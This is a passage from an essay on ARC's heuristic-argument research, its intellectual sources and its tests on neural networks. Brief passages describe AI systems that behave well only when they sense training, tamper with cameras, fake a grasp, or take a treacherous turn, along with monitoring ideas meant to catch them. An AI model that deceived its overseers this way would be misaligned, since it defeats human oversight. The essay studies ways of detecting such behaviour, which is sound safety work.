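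An estimator that gets constants right, is linear and respects proofs would be safe from these attacks. Once it has a proof that a collection of bets can't lose money, it can't give the collection a negative estimated value. These properties therefore amount to a Dutch book condition that covers only the proofs supplied. This is close to the idea behind logical induction, although it applies immediately instead of in the long run. The condition doesn't include the presumption of independence. Prices can be consistent even if the estimate for the product of two unrelated coin tosses is 0.9, provided that the estimates for the other three outcomes sum to 0.1.

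*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests language models that forecast world events by asking them logically related questions and measuring how much an arbitrageur could earn from their answers. If a model gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning the same election, an arbitrageur could sell, for 60 cents each, a ticket on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The arbitrageur would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

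The test gives a result immediately, whereas an ordinary score is available only after the events have happened. Paleka and colleagues found that their consistency measures correlated with the models' later accuracy. But the test needs only a classical Dutch book over a finite set of questions, with no deductive process, growing list of traders or claim about the long run. It also doesn't take into account how the model reached its answers, so a forecaster that derived 73% from a heuristic argument would get the same score as one that had copied the number.

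## Where did the authors of heuristic arguments get their ideas?

Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2022 that Tao had already stated the presumption of independence in essentially the same form in a 2012 blog post, *The probabilistic heuristic justification of the ABC conjecture*. They wanted to add a formal theory, which they hoped would help people understand neural networks. The papers show much less borrowing from logical uncertainty than Christiano's earlier work on it with MIRI would suggest.

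### Tao's two rules

Tao's post discusses how to assign probabilities to claims that are simply true or false. His "basic heuristic" is that events should behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for them to be strongly correlated. His "advanced heuristic" is that if events have an obvious correlation and no other suspected ones, they should behave as if they were independent once we account for whatever causes that correlation.

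Christiano and colleagues quote both rules and say they have no revisions to propose. They take the name "probabilistic heuristic argument" from Tao and describe their account of twin primes as essentially a restatement of his. They acknowledge this direct inheritance in their introduction.

The advanced rule is also behind some of their corrections. In the chain of five correlated quantities, it justifies treating y₁ and y₃ as independent once y₂ is fixed. It also provides the correction for repeated links in their estimate for round trips through a network. Let A mean that the randomly chosen links leave each point exactly once, B that they arrive at each point exactly once, and U that no link is repeated. The basic rule estimates the probability of A and B together as P(A)·P(B). If A and B are instead independent given U, then

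P(A and B) = P(U) · P(A given U) · P(B given U) = P(A)·P(B) / P(U)

The last step works because A and B each imply U. If P(A) and P(B) are both 1% and P(U) is 10%, the estimate is 0.1%, ten times what the basic rule gives.

Tao left it to the mathematician to decide which correlations are obvious, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that could take the relevant arguments as input and combine them. Their 2022 paper calls Tao's post the most similar presentation they had found. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues described the 2022 paper as the first in-depth attempt they knew of to formalise this style of reasoning.

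### Random primes and random powers

The 2022 paper also draws on two older arguments from number theory. In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed replacing the primes with a random set that contains each whole number x with probability 1/ln x. If a statement is true of almost every such set, it is probably true of the primes. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam replaced the nth powers in Fermat's last theorem with a random set of similar density and proved that the corresponding statement would almost surely be true.

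Christiano and colleagues call such random models the closest thing to a formalisation of heuristic arguments. They estimated that Cramér's model alone would justify about 30% of the conjectures in their sample of unsolved problems from Wikipedia, and that the kind of argument used for Fermat's last theorem would justify about another 6%. But each model covers a narrow range of questions, and nobody has one for SHA-256 or the pool table. Mathematicians also decide informally which questions a model suits.

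The models also need corrections, such as the 30% increase in the estimated number of twin primes. Christiano and colleagues point out that if people could make corrections by proving facts about the primes and then considering only the random sets that share those facts, they could reach any conclusion. For example, the claim that no twin primes lie between 10,000 and 10,100 is false, but it has a probability of about 30% in Cramér's model. The statement "either that claim is true or no even number above 2 is prime" is easy to prove because its second half is true. But a random set almost surely contains some even numbers above 2, so it can satisfy the statement only if the first half is true. Restricting the model to sets that satisfy the statement therefore gives the false claim a probability of 1.

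Christiano and colleagues therefore wanted to derive rules like Cramér's from simpler principles instead of adding them to a long list of assumptions. They sketch such a derivation for the 1/ln x rule. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it. If divisibility by different primes is independent, the probability ρ(x) that x is prime is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p smaller than x. Increasing x by a small amount h adds about ρ(x)·h primes to the product, and each reduces it by a fraction of about 1/x. So ρ falls at a rate of ρ²/x, and ρ(x) = 1/ln x is a solution to this equation.

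This derivation wrongly treats divisibility by different primes as independent. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so if none of those smaller primes divides a number, the larger ones can't rule it out as a prime. The product over the actual primes below 100 is about 0.12, whereas 1/ln 100 is about 0.22. The derivation still gets the right answer because it uses its own estimate of how many primes there are instead of the actual primes.

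### Methods that others already used

Christiano and colleagues name no source for some of their other methods. Their pool-table calculation treats different balls as independent, and they note that it would take no longer for 10²⁰ gas molecules than for 15 balls. Ludwig Boltzmann made a similar assumption about colliding molecules in 1872, when he worked out how a gas approaches equilibrium. The 2022 paper does not mention him, but it cites two more recent papers from statistical physics as examples of heuristic arguments. One is about random logical formulas and the other is about the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours.

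Maximum entropy also has a history in physics. Starting in 1957, E. T. Jaynes argued that it was a general rule for reasoning from incomplete information. Garrabrant and colleagues list him in their 2017 paper among the Bayesian writers who influenced their methods. Christiano and colleagues also use maximum entropy, but they don't cite anyone for it.

Cumulants are a standard tool in statistics, and setting the higher ones to zero is an old approximation. In the 1960s, turbulence researchers who set fourth-order cumulants to zero found that their equations could produce negative energies. Energy here is an average of squared velocities, so this is much the same failure as cumulant propagation's negative variances. Christiano and colleagues cite no work of this kind. They may have learned the approximation from general mathematical training or worked it out themselves, and the paper does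 not show which.

Theoretical computer science may be a more specific source. Researchers in that field often prove that a polynomial can't be negative by writing it as a sum of squares. They also use pseudo-expectations, rules for assigning values to polynomials of limited degree. A pseudo-expectation gives constants their own value, is linear, and never gives a square a negative value, but it may not describe any probability distribution. The first three properties on the 2022 list are very similar, except that they refer to proofs in general instead of squares. The paper also writes its estimates with Ẽ, the usual symbol for a pseudo-expectation.

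Christiano and colleagues do not use the term "pseudo-expectation", but they say that an estimator that respects sum-of-squares proofs would be a major step towards their goal. The evidence that they drew on pseudo-expectations is circumstantial, but the match is probably closer than any between the 2022 paper and logical induction. In 2024, Christiano and colleagues replaced the symbol Ẽ with G, for "guesser", to emphasise that heuristic estimates differ from expected values in important ways.

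The 2022 paper cites no work on machine learning. It justifies the Gaussian default by maximum entropy, but a wide neural network provides a different reason for it. Each value in a layer is a sum of many terms from the layer before, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution if the terms are only weakly related. The covariance version of the method has a separate source in neural network research, a formula that Wright and colleagues published in 2024.

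### Five references out of 24

The reference list of the 2022 paper gives a rough idea of which fields its authors had in mind:

| Subject | Number of references |
|---|---|
| Number theory | 10 |
| Probabilities for logical sentences | 5 |
| Cryptography and computational complexity | 4 |
| Logic and unprovable statements | 3 |
| Statistical physics | 2 |

Christiano and colleagues cite five works on logical uncertainty, a fifth of their reference list: Gaifman's 2004 paper, the papers by Hutter and Demski, Christiano's 2014 report, and *Logical Induction*. They don't take a definition, theorem or algorithm from any of these works. They cite four in a short passage on related work, where they write that these approaches have mostly concerned coherence and inductive reasoning and don't provide a heuristic estimator.

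All five appear together in an appendix as examples of non-dogmatism, a feature the authors discuss mainly to set it aside. They ask whether a heuristic estimator could be sound, meaning that valid arguments could never permanently reduce a true statement's probability to zero. An estimator could achieve this trivially by giving every statement a nonzero probability until someone disproves it. The authors would find this uninteresting, because they want to know whether true statements are plausible for a reason, and they question whether a sentence should keep some probability of being true "just because".

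Their description of non-dogmatism isn't entirely accurate either. They call it a defining property of many existing methods and include Hutter's among the examples. But when Hutter's conditions are applied to arithmetic, they force some sentences that the axioms do not refute to have probability zero, including the claim that arithmetic is inconsistent. This matters little to the argument, but it suggests that they were referring to a familiar body of work rather than building on its details.

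The appendix is also the only place where they cite Christiano's 2014 report, and they do not say what was in it. They also do not cite *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), a paper partly funded by MIRI that proposes a "Bayesian notion of approximation algorithm" and cites Gaifman, Hutter, Demski and Christiano. Judging by its title and references, it is one of the first papers one would expect a study continuing this literature to cite. Christiano and colleagues may still have known about it, but its absence makes it less likely that they set out to continue this literature.

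The question of when a system can trust its own reasoning is more likely to have been inherited. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a proof system can prove "if this system proves the statement, then the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. MIRI studied this obstacle to self-trust because it wanted to know how an agent could trust a successor that reasons in the same way.

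Christiano and colleagues raise a similar question about heuristic estimators. Suppose someone shows that an argument for a high value of X exists but does not supply it. An estimator that trusts itself should raise its estimate of X even before seeing the argument. They think Löb's theorem may not prevent this, because the estimator would treat the argument's existence as a reason to believe the conclusion without committing to the claim that such arguments are always right.

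They apply the idea to ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For any finite selection of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the selection is consistent, and it can prove that such a proof exists for every finite selection. An estimator that treated the existence of these proofs as strong evidence could estimate that every selection is almost surely consistent. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC as a whole would almost surely be consistent too. ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

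This is close to what Christiano had worked on at MIRI, but the 2022 paper cites only Löb. The paper calls its discussion of this speculative and recommends that most readers skip it. The definition of a heuristic estimator, the six properties and cumulant propagation don't depend on that discussion, so this looks more like a shared problem than a method taken from MIRI.

### The authors' own routes

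Christiano's connection with MIRI is easy to document. In 2013 he wrote *Definability of truth in probabilistic logic* with several others, about how far a system of probabilities can describe itself. When MIRI announced his 2014 report, he was a student at Berkeley and a MIRI research associate. According to the announcement, he wanted to take a broader look at probability and the theory of knowledge "from an algorithmic perspective" before returning to reflection and truth. In 2015 he wrote a paper with Benja Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, credits that paper with helping to answer a question about players who have to predict one another.

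Christiano's interest in efficient algorithms is probably the clearest continuity between his work for MIRI and his work at ARC. In his 2014 abstract he promises a tractable algorithm for a reasoner with limited resources, and the goal of the 2022 paper is an efficient program. MIRI, however, was not looking for practical algorithms, as Soares wrote in reply to a complaint about running time. It started with ideal methods such as Solomonoff induction, a way of making predictions that no computer can carry out, and tried to work towards less idealized ones. This suggests that ARC's interest in efficiency came from Christiano rather than from MIRI.

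Neyman describes a different route. His thesis is on "algorithmic Bayesian epistemology", reasoning about uncertainty when limits on computation, information or communication rule out the ideal answer. He says that an undergraduate project on rewarding accurate forecasts was instrumental in his choice of subject, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's work on disagreement may have inspired the whole direction of his research. Aaronson showed that two people who start with the same assumptions but have different information can quickly come close to agreement just by telling each other their estimates.

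Neyman's introduction divides earlier work on the computational limits of reasoning into approximate Bayesian inference and bounded rationality, and does not mention logical uncertainty. It covers prediction markets in some detail, and another chapter is about how to pay forecasters without creating opportunities for arbitrage. These are close to the tools Garrabrant used, but Neyman traces them to economics and computer science. So at least one of the authors knew from a separate literature how markets can turn beliefs into prices.

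The two groups also shared some sources. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues credit Aaronson with a compelling case that computational complexity must play a part in any answer to questions about logical uncertainty, although they refer to a different paper from the one that inspired Neyman. Both groups also say they draw on Bayesian probability. Christiano and colleagues compare a heuristic estimate to an observer's beliefs about a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An observer who doesn't know the bias gives heads a probability of 1/2, while one who knows it uses the bias itself. A set of arguments describes what an estimator knows, just as knowing or not knowing the bias distinguishes the two observers. Because Garrabrant's group also started from Bayesian ideas, a resemblance of this kind does not show that one group learned it from the other.

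### The dispute of 2016

Researchers already disagreed about whether AI safety needed a theory of this kind while MIRI was developing one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which was considering a grant to MIRI, asked twelve anonymous reviewers, four of them its own technical advisers, to assess three recent papers. Two were the papers on inductive coherence and on learning from delayed answers. The third described a theorem prover that could reason about proofs in its own system.

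Soares responded with MIRI's case. He expected any artificial general intelligence to face problems that it could not fully reason through, and he doubted that people could make its reasoning reliable without understanding the principles behind it. He argued that a theory of probability for reasoners with limited deductive ability would make it easier to design systems that reason on principles people could understand. He did not expect practical systems to be based on logic, but MIRI studied logical sentences because mathematicians already had a good formal language for claims such as "this program outputs 7".

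The external reviewer of the theorem-proving paper called its results an important milestone and encouraged follow-on work, but both internal reviewers were sceptical. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one wrote that self-trust is probably not a problem for reasoners that use probabilities and judge their own reliability by the same kinds of evidence as people do. That reviewer also thought developers would probably have to train systems to reason well and then learn from experience how reliable they were. The other internal reviewer expected advanced systems to use logic when useful, but not to reason mainly by proving theorems, and suggested that an agent could add enough axioms to trust a long but finite series of successors.

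Soares replied that MIRI wasn't planning to run agents of this kind, so choosing a large number would treat the symptom without explaining the problem. He agreed that real agents would rely on heuristics, but argued that if those heuristics approximate a method that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either. This warning is reasonable, but it applies only if practical systems do approximate such a method, which the internal reviewers doubted.

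One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gives sensible probabilities and earlier methods don't, and pointed out that searching through all proofs takes exponential time. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness, but answered that even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress because earlier ideal theories could not be computed at all. Another reviewer argued that the paper was about a reasoner's power rather than its safety, because a system that misses a pattern could still be safe if it is suitably uncertain. That objection also seems to apply to much of logical induction, because the requirement to resist exploitation favors reasoners that find every efficiently detectable pattern.

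Christiano has only a small part in this record. The first internal reviewer agreed with his post *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, then gave their own reasons for doubt. The review was about self-trust, not logical uncertainty in general, so it doesn't show that Christiano thought a theory of logical uncertainty was unnecessary.

Soares thought the two sides agreed on one important prediction, that by default people would not have a strong, principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. He suspected that they disagreed about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding. He also thought basic research could change which kind of AI came first, and believed Open Philanthropy's advisers were less optimistic about this.

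ARC's later position partly agreed with both sides. Christiano and colleagues study trained networks, which they say people understand mainly by running them on huge numbers of examples. This is the situation the internal reviewer had expected. But Christiano and colleagues worry that relying on such tests could lead to catastrophic failures in the long term. They looked for a better way to analyse the networks developers were already building, rather than trying to replace them with a kind of AI that would be easier to understand.

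### Eliciting latent knowledge

One of the problems they hoped to solve was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling human face. It may have inferred that a smiling person will be in the room, or that someone will tamper with the camera to show a smiling face when nobody is there. The prediction is the same in both cases, so checking it against the camera's images does not reveal which inference led to it.

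Christiano and colleagues hoped that a heuristic argument could distinguish these cases by showing why the model makes its prediction. An argument that explains the predictions in terms of people in the room might account for the model's behaviour on ordinary examples but not on the one with the tampered camera. They say that this use requires a deductive estimator. Sampling would show how often the model predicts a smiling face, but not what produces the prediction. This practical reason for separating deductive from inductive estimates did not come from logical induction.

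They also explain why they did not rely on the two existing alternatives, interpretability and formal verification. Interpretability research usually aims to help people understand what a model is doing, but some models may not work in a way that people can understand. Formal verification requires complete certainty, and even simple properties of very small networks may have no feasible proofs. A machine could check a formal heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the argument could be uncertain and open to revision, like most human explanations.

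This motive gives the theory a different purpose from MIRI's. Soares wanted to understand how an AI system should reason about computations too long for it to carry out, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted a tool for reasoning about an AI system, which is itself a computation that people cannot fully analyse. They say they are mainly interested in using heuristic arguments to reason about neural networks, and do not expect the theory to capture the reasoning that networks perform.

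The same tool might also estimate the probability of rare failures, or of failures in situations that nobody can sample. Developers could use these estimates to judge a finished model, or possibly during training to make failures less likely. Christiano and colleagues warned that neither application was straightforward, and the 2022 paper did not demonstrate either on a neural network.

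## What have tests on neural networks found?

Deductive estimates now beat random sampling on wide networks with random weights, in some cases by a factor of about 1,000. Trained networks have been much harder. By January 2026, ARC thought it more or less understood a trained network with 32 weights, but it had failed to understand one with 432.

### What an explanation of a network is for

One purpose of heuristic arguments is low probability estimation. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) take a model, a formal description of its inputs and a yes-or-no property of its outputs, and try to estimate how often the property holds when it is too rare for sampling to detect. Rare failures matter at scale. A failure that happens once in a hundred million requests will happen about ten times a day in a service that handles a billion requests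 daily.

Rare inputs can also become common after release, for instance when people search for prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Wu and Hilton also consider a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. Testers could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. They would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that the model could not cause one by accident.

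The other purpose is to distinguish cases in which the same output has different causes, as with the camera that shows a smiling face because someone tampered with it. *Heuristic Arguments* (Neyman, 2023) gives a real example from OpenAI, where researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

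The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* calls this problem mechanism distinction and names mechanistic anomaly detection as the most promising approach. Researchers would explain the model's behaviour on inputs they trust, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its output on each new input. If it didn't, they would treat the output as suspect even if it looked normal. Filan (2023), who interviewed ARC's Mark Xu, describes the hope that unusual activity inside a network could warn of a treacherous turn, when a system that has behaved well suddenly stops doing so. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director still lists detecting misalignment as a main use for such explanations.

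This kind of alarm needs an explanation of the network to start from, so ARC's published experiments have mostly tested whether people or algorithms can explain a network well enough to predict a number, such as its accuracy or the probability of a rare output.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

Surprise accounting measures how good an explanation is. It comes from the Alignment Research Center's 2024 *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so ten fair coins all landing heads carry ten bits. An explanation's total is the surprise in the facts it relies on plus the surprise that remains in the behaviour once we accept those facts.

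Suppose, for example, that a circuit with eight input bits outputs 1 for all 256 possible inputs:

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left in the behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| A test of every input | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| The last gate is an OR and its two inputs are always opposite | 22 | 0 | 22 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, for a total of 256 bits. Testing every input moves those bits from the outputs to the explanation without reducing the total, which fits Christiano and colleagues' view that exhaustive checking is a bad explanation.

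If the last gate could have been an AND or an OR, learning that it is an OR takes one bit. If its two inputs behave like independent fair coin tosses, the OR outputs 1 with probability 3/4. That leaves log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, for each of the 256 inputs.

The best explanation uses earlier parts of the circuit. Suppose the two halves of the circuit leading to the final OR gate have the same wiring, and each has 20 gates that could be AND or OR. If all 20 pairs match, that counts as 20 bits, and a NOT at the end of one half, which could have been missing, counts as one more. The two halves then always give opposite results, so the OR gate always outputs 1.

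The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post about very small trained models, uses this total to define a full understanding. An explanation qualifies if its total surprise is as low as the amount of selection that produced the model, with both measured in bits. Finding a circuit with the features in our example by trying random circuits of that kind would take about 2²², or four million, attempts, so an explanation with 22 bits of surprise would qualify.

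The idea resembles the minimum description length principle in statistics, which favours the model that gives the shortest description of a dataset. The idea uses a standard measure of surprise from information theory, and nothing in the calculation comes from logical uncertainty research.

### Full proofs for a small transformer

A proof would be better than an estimate if one were feasible. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), with support from ARC, tested how much they could prove about a network's performance. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

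The researchers then worked out how the networks did it. Each had one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number in the list gets. It gave any number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, and copied the numbers it attended to into the output. The rest of the network hardly mattered. Removing the part that let attention depend on the order of the numbers changed the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

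Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to write 102 proof strategies. Each is a calculation that takes a network's weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. These are some of the averages across the 151 networks:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
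| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid most of these checks | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the network with simpler versions | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with errors bounded only by singular values | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It works because the network treats the numbers almost separately, so results for lists with few different numbers also limit what the network can do on other lists. Even shorter proofs had to rely on more of the explanation and gave much weaker guarantees. The last proof is useless because its guarantee is no better than random guessing, which would be right 1.6% of the time.

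Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. The explanation accounts for most of what each part of a network does and leaves a small remainder that looks like noise. A proof can't assume that these remainders cancel out, so it has to allow for the worst combination. The singular values in the table measure the most that a matrix can stretch any input, whether or not that input ever occurs.

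A simple calculation shows how quickly the worst case can outgrow the typical one. Suppose 64 leftover terms are each 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are unrelated, their sum is typically about 0.8 in size, but it could be as large as 6.4. If the next stage adds up 64 such sums, each multiplied by 0.1 or −0.1, the typical result falls to about 0.64, while the worst case rises to about 41.

The presumption of independence would give the typical figure, which is probably the clearest practical reason to prefer it to proof. But it gives no guarantee, because the signs might be related. Gabriel Wu later drafted a heuristic explanation of the same network for ARC.

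*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two further papers on compact proofs. It presents compact proofs as a way to score explanations that researchers have found by other means, since a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound or a shorter proof. This use seems more realistic than certifying large models. The 2024 proofs combine matrix algebra with checks of individual cases and don't assign a probability to anything unproved. They use no definitions or theorems from logical uncertainty research.

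### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton tested how closely they could estimate the probability of a rare output, without requiring proof. They used three existing transformers, with one, two and four layers, that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of 48,262. They defined eight sources of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words, with each token independent of the others. For each source, they chose up to 256 target tokens that a model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs.

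Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. Each method had a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, so few that ordinary sampling would almost never have seen a target token.

Importance sampling tests more of the inputs that are likely to produce the target, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. For example, suppose a model outputs the target exactly when the input ends with a word that ends one in 10,000 inputs. We could make half of our test inputs end with that word and count each success as 1/5,000. The average is then 1/10,000, the true probability. One version of the method (ITGIS) adjusts the frequency of each input token separately. The other (MHIS) changes one token at a time in a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

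Activation extrapolation uses the network's internal values on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would enter a region they have not yet reached. The main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the 512 numbers that the model computes just before its output and rescales them so that they are uncorrelated. It then splits each record into a part a, which lies along a direction that favours the target, and a remainder b. Under the presumption of independence, any a could have occurred with any b, so QLD can recombine the parts of 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these in which the target has the highest score. A simpler baseline (GLD) fits a Gaussian curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

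For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low costs about 6.7, while one ten times too high costs about 1.4. These are the average penalties, where lower is better:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
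| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best overall, and QLD had the lowest penalty in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input source, which was Spanish text with the one-layer model. The results also suggest that QLD loses much of its advantage over a constant guess as models get deeper.

QLD performs worse than the importance-sampling methods at least partly because it assumes that a and b are independent. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, its performance improved but levelled off before matching those methods. More samples would have removed the chance error, so the remaining error had to come from this assumption.

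Rescaling removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still be related. Suppose that *a* is large on one input in 300, *b* is large on a different one in 300, and the two are never large on the same input. Their correlation is only about −0.003. If the target token appears only when both are large, its true probability is zero, but recombining the records would give an estimate of about one in 90,000.

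Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the rare output. If a model computed SHA-256, nobody could find an input that produces a given output, but they could still estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. Wu and Hilton also pointed out that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is much the same as adversarial training, in which developers find bad inputs and train on them. Training a model to lower a different kind of estimate might help when developers can't find bad inputs.

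The experiment draws directly on ARC's theory, since QLD applies the presumption of independence and the paper cites Christiano and colleagues for it. None of the four methods uses a definition or theorem from logical induction, so the experiment has no direct link to logical uncertainty. The only work by Garrabrant that the paper cites is about deceptive models, written with Evan Hubinger and others.

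### A later test changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same three models and eight input sources but objected to a step in the earlier scoring. The penalty is infinite when the estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula whose constants they had chosen using the true probabilities of other tokens. This turned zeros into small positive numbers of about the right size, but someone using these methods on a real model wouldn't know any of the true probabilities.

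Without the adjustment, the importance-sampling methods often return exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu therefore designed a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

GA-AMLS is a proposed method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of the network's internal states, keeps those closest to producing the event, copies them, changes the copies at random, and repeats. If half the population passes each of 30 stages, the estimated probability is 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion.

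When the penalty was about equal for overestimates and underestimates, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the penalty was much larger for underestimates, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. So the 2024 result no longer shows that importance sampling is generally the best choice, even on these models. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but someone who has to investigate every alarm might not.

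The new method also assumes independence. To move the copies around, it needs a description of which internal states are typical, and the default one treats the rescaled coordinates as independent, with more extreme values than a Gaussian. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this and attribute some large underestimates to the description's poor fit. The method's statistical tools come from earlier work on rare events in physics and particle simulation, not from logical uncertainty research.

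These models are still tiny, and the output is a single token. Parulekar and Liu describe another 2026 study, by Angell and colleagues, that estimates how often a model gives a harmful full-length answer to a fixed prompt. It also uses importance sampling, with a deliberately unsafe version of the model to produce more harmful answers.

### Random networks

According to Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC moved from language models to theoretical work on simpler networks, multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In 2026, Wilson Wu (not the Gabriel Wu of the 2024 paper) and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on these networks. The task was to estimate the average of each output over independent Gaussian inputs for a particular set of weights.

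The researchers varied the number of values in each layer from 4 to 256, the number of hidden layers from 2 to 12, and the highest order K of the tracked cumulants from 1 to 4. They compared every estimate with the average of 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) samples and repeated each test with five sets of random weights. They counted arithmetic operations to make the comparison fair. For a network of width 256 with four hidden layers, for instance, covariance propagation takes about as many operations as 700 samples.

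For networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error around 1,000 times lower than sampling, which would need about 1,000 times as many operations to match that error. With four hidden layers, their error was around 10 to 100 times lower. Spacing the samples more carefully improved on ordinary sampling only by a factor of about 1 to 10.

The theory predicts this advantage for wide networks. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their faster algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the width n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mainly used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two other common functions gave similar results.

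When the researchers removed two corrections from cumulant propagation, its error stopped falling with width and it could no longer compete with sampling. One of these corrections is to calculate variances exactly and approximate only the covariances between different values. If a Gaussian value has mean 0 and variance 1, its variance after ReLU is about 0.341. The simplest approximation for covariances, applied to that value and itself, gives 0.25, which is 27% too low, and making the network wider doesn't reduce this error. For two different values with a covariance of 1/16, which is typical at width 256, the approximation is off by only about 2%.

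Depth is the main weakness of Wu and colleagues' algorithm. They conjecture that its squared error grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of layers, and their measurements roughly agree. The error of sampling doesn't depend on L. With eight hidden layers at width 256, the more efficient versions of the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking higher cumulants could make the estimates worse. They don't know how to match sampling on very deep networks, or on narrow ones when the target error is very small.

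The method was also much better than sampling at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last activation function so that it output 1 when its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With the same number of operations as 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. It was more accurate than every alternative down to a probability of roughly one in 50 million. Below that, no method did much better than always estimating zero.

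One of the alternatives estimated the mean and variance by sampling and assumed a Gaussian curve, much like the simple baseline from 2024. Adding the third cumulant improved its estimates, and calculating that cumulant from the weights worked better than measuring it from samples. This is good evidence that the deductive part of the method helped improve the estimates.

The advantage is less certain in practice. The operation counts leave out redundant work that the current program still does, and the program spends much of its running time on steps that make up a small share of the count. Measured in seconds, the method beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers but generally did worse than the counts suggest.

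Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples. They suggest that their estimates become less reliable once training has changed the weights. Sampling errors also tend to cancel over many training steps, while the errors of a deductive estimate may all be in the same direction.

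Apart from cumulant propagation itself, the ingredients of these algorithms come from probability theory, statistical physics and research on neural networks. The reference list contains no work on logical uncertainty, and none of the theorems or experiments depends on any.

### Very small trained networks

The models in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and ARC trained them on simple tasks. The ones it has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and pick the position of the second-largest. In the smallest case the list has two numbers, so the network has to pick the smaller one. This network has ten weights and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 lists.

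The network gives each position a score and picks the position with the higher score. If the two numbers are x and y, the difference between the scores is always ax − by, where a and b are positive and depend on which of six regions (x, y) is in. The network is right when this difference has the same sign as x − y. In four regions, it is enough to know which of a and b is larger. The other two contain the line where x equals y, so a and b have to be almost equal there. They agree to within one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), which implies an error rate of about one in 13,000 (2π × 2,048).

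ARC counts the surprise in this explanation as follows:

- The signs of the ten weights cost 10 bits.
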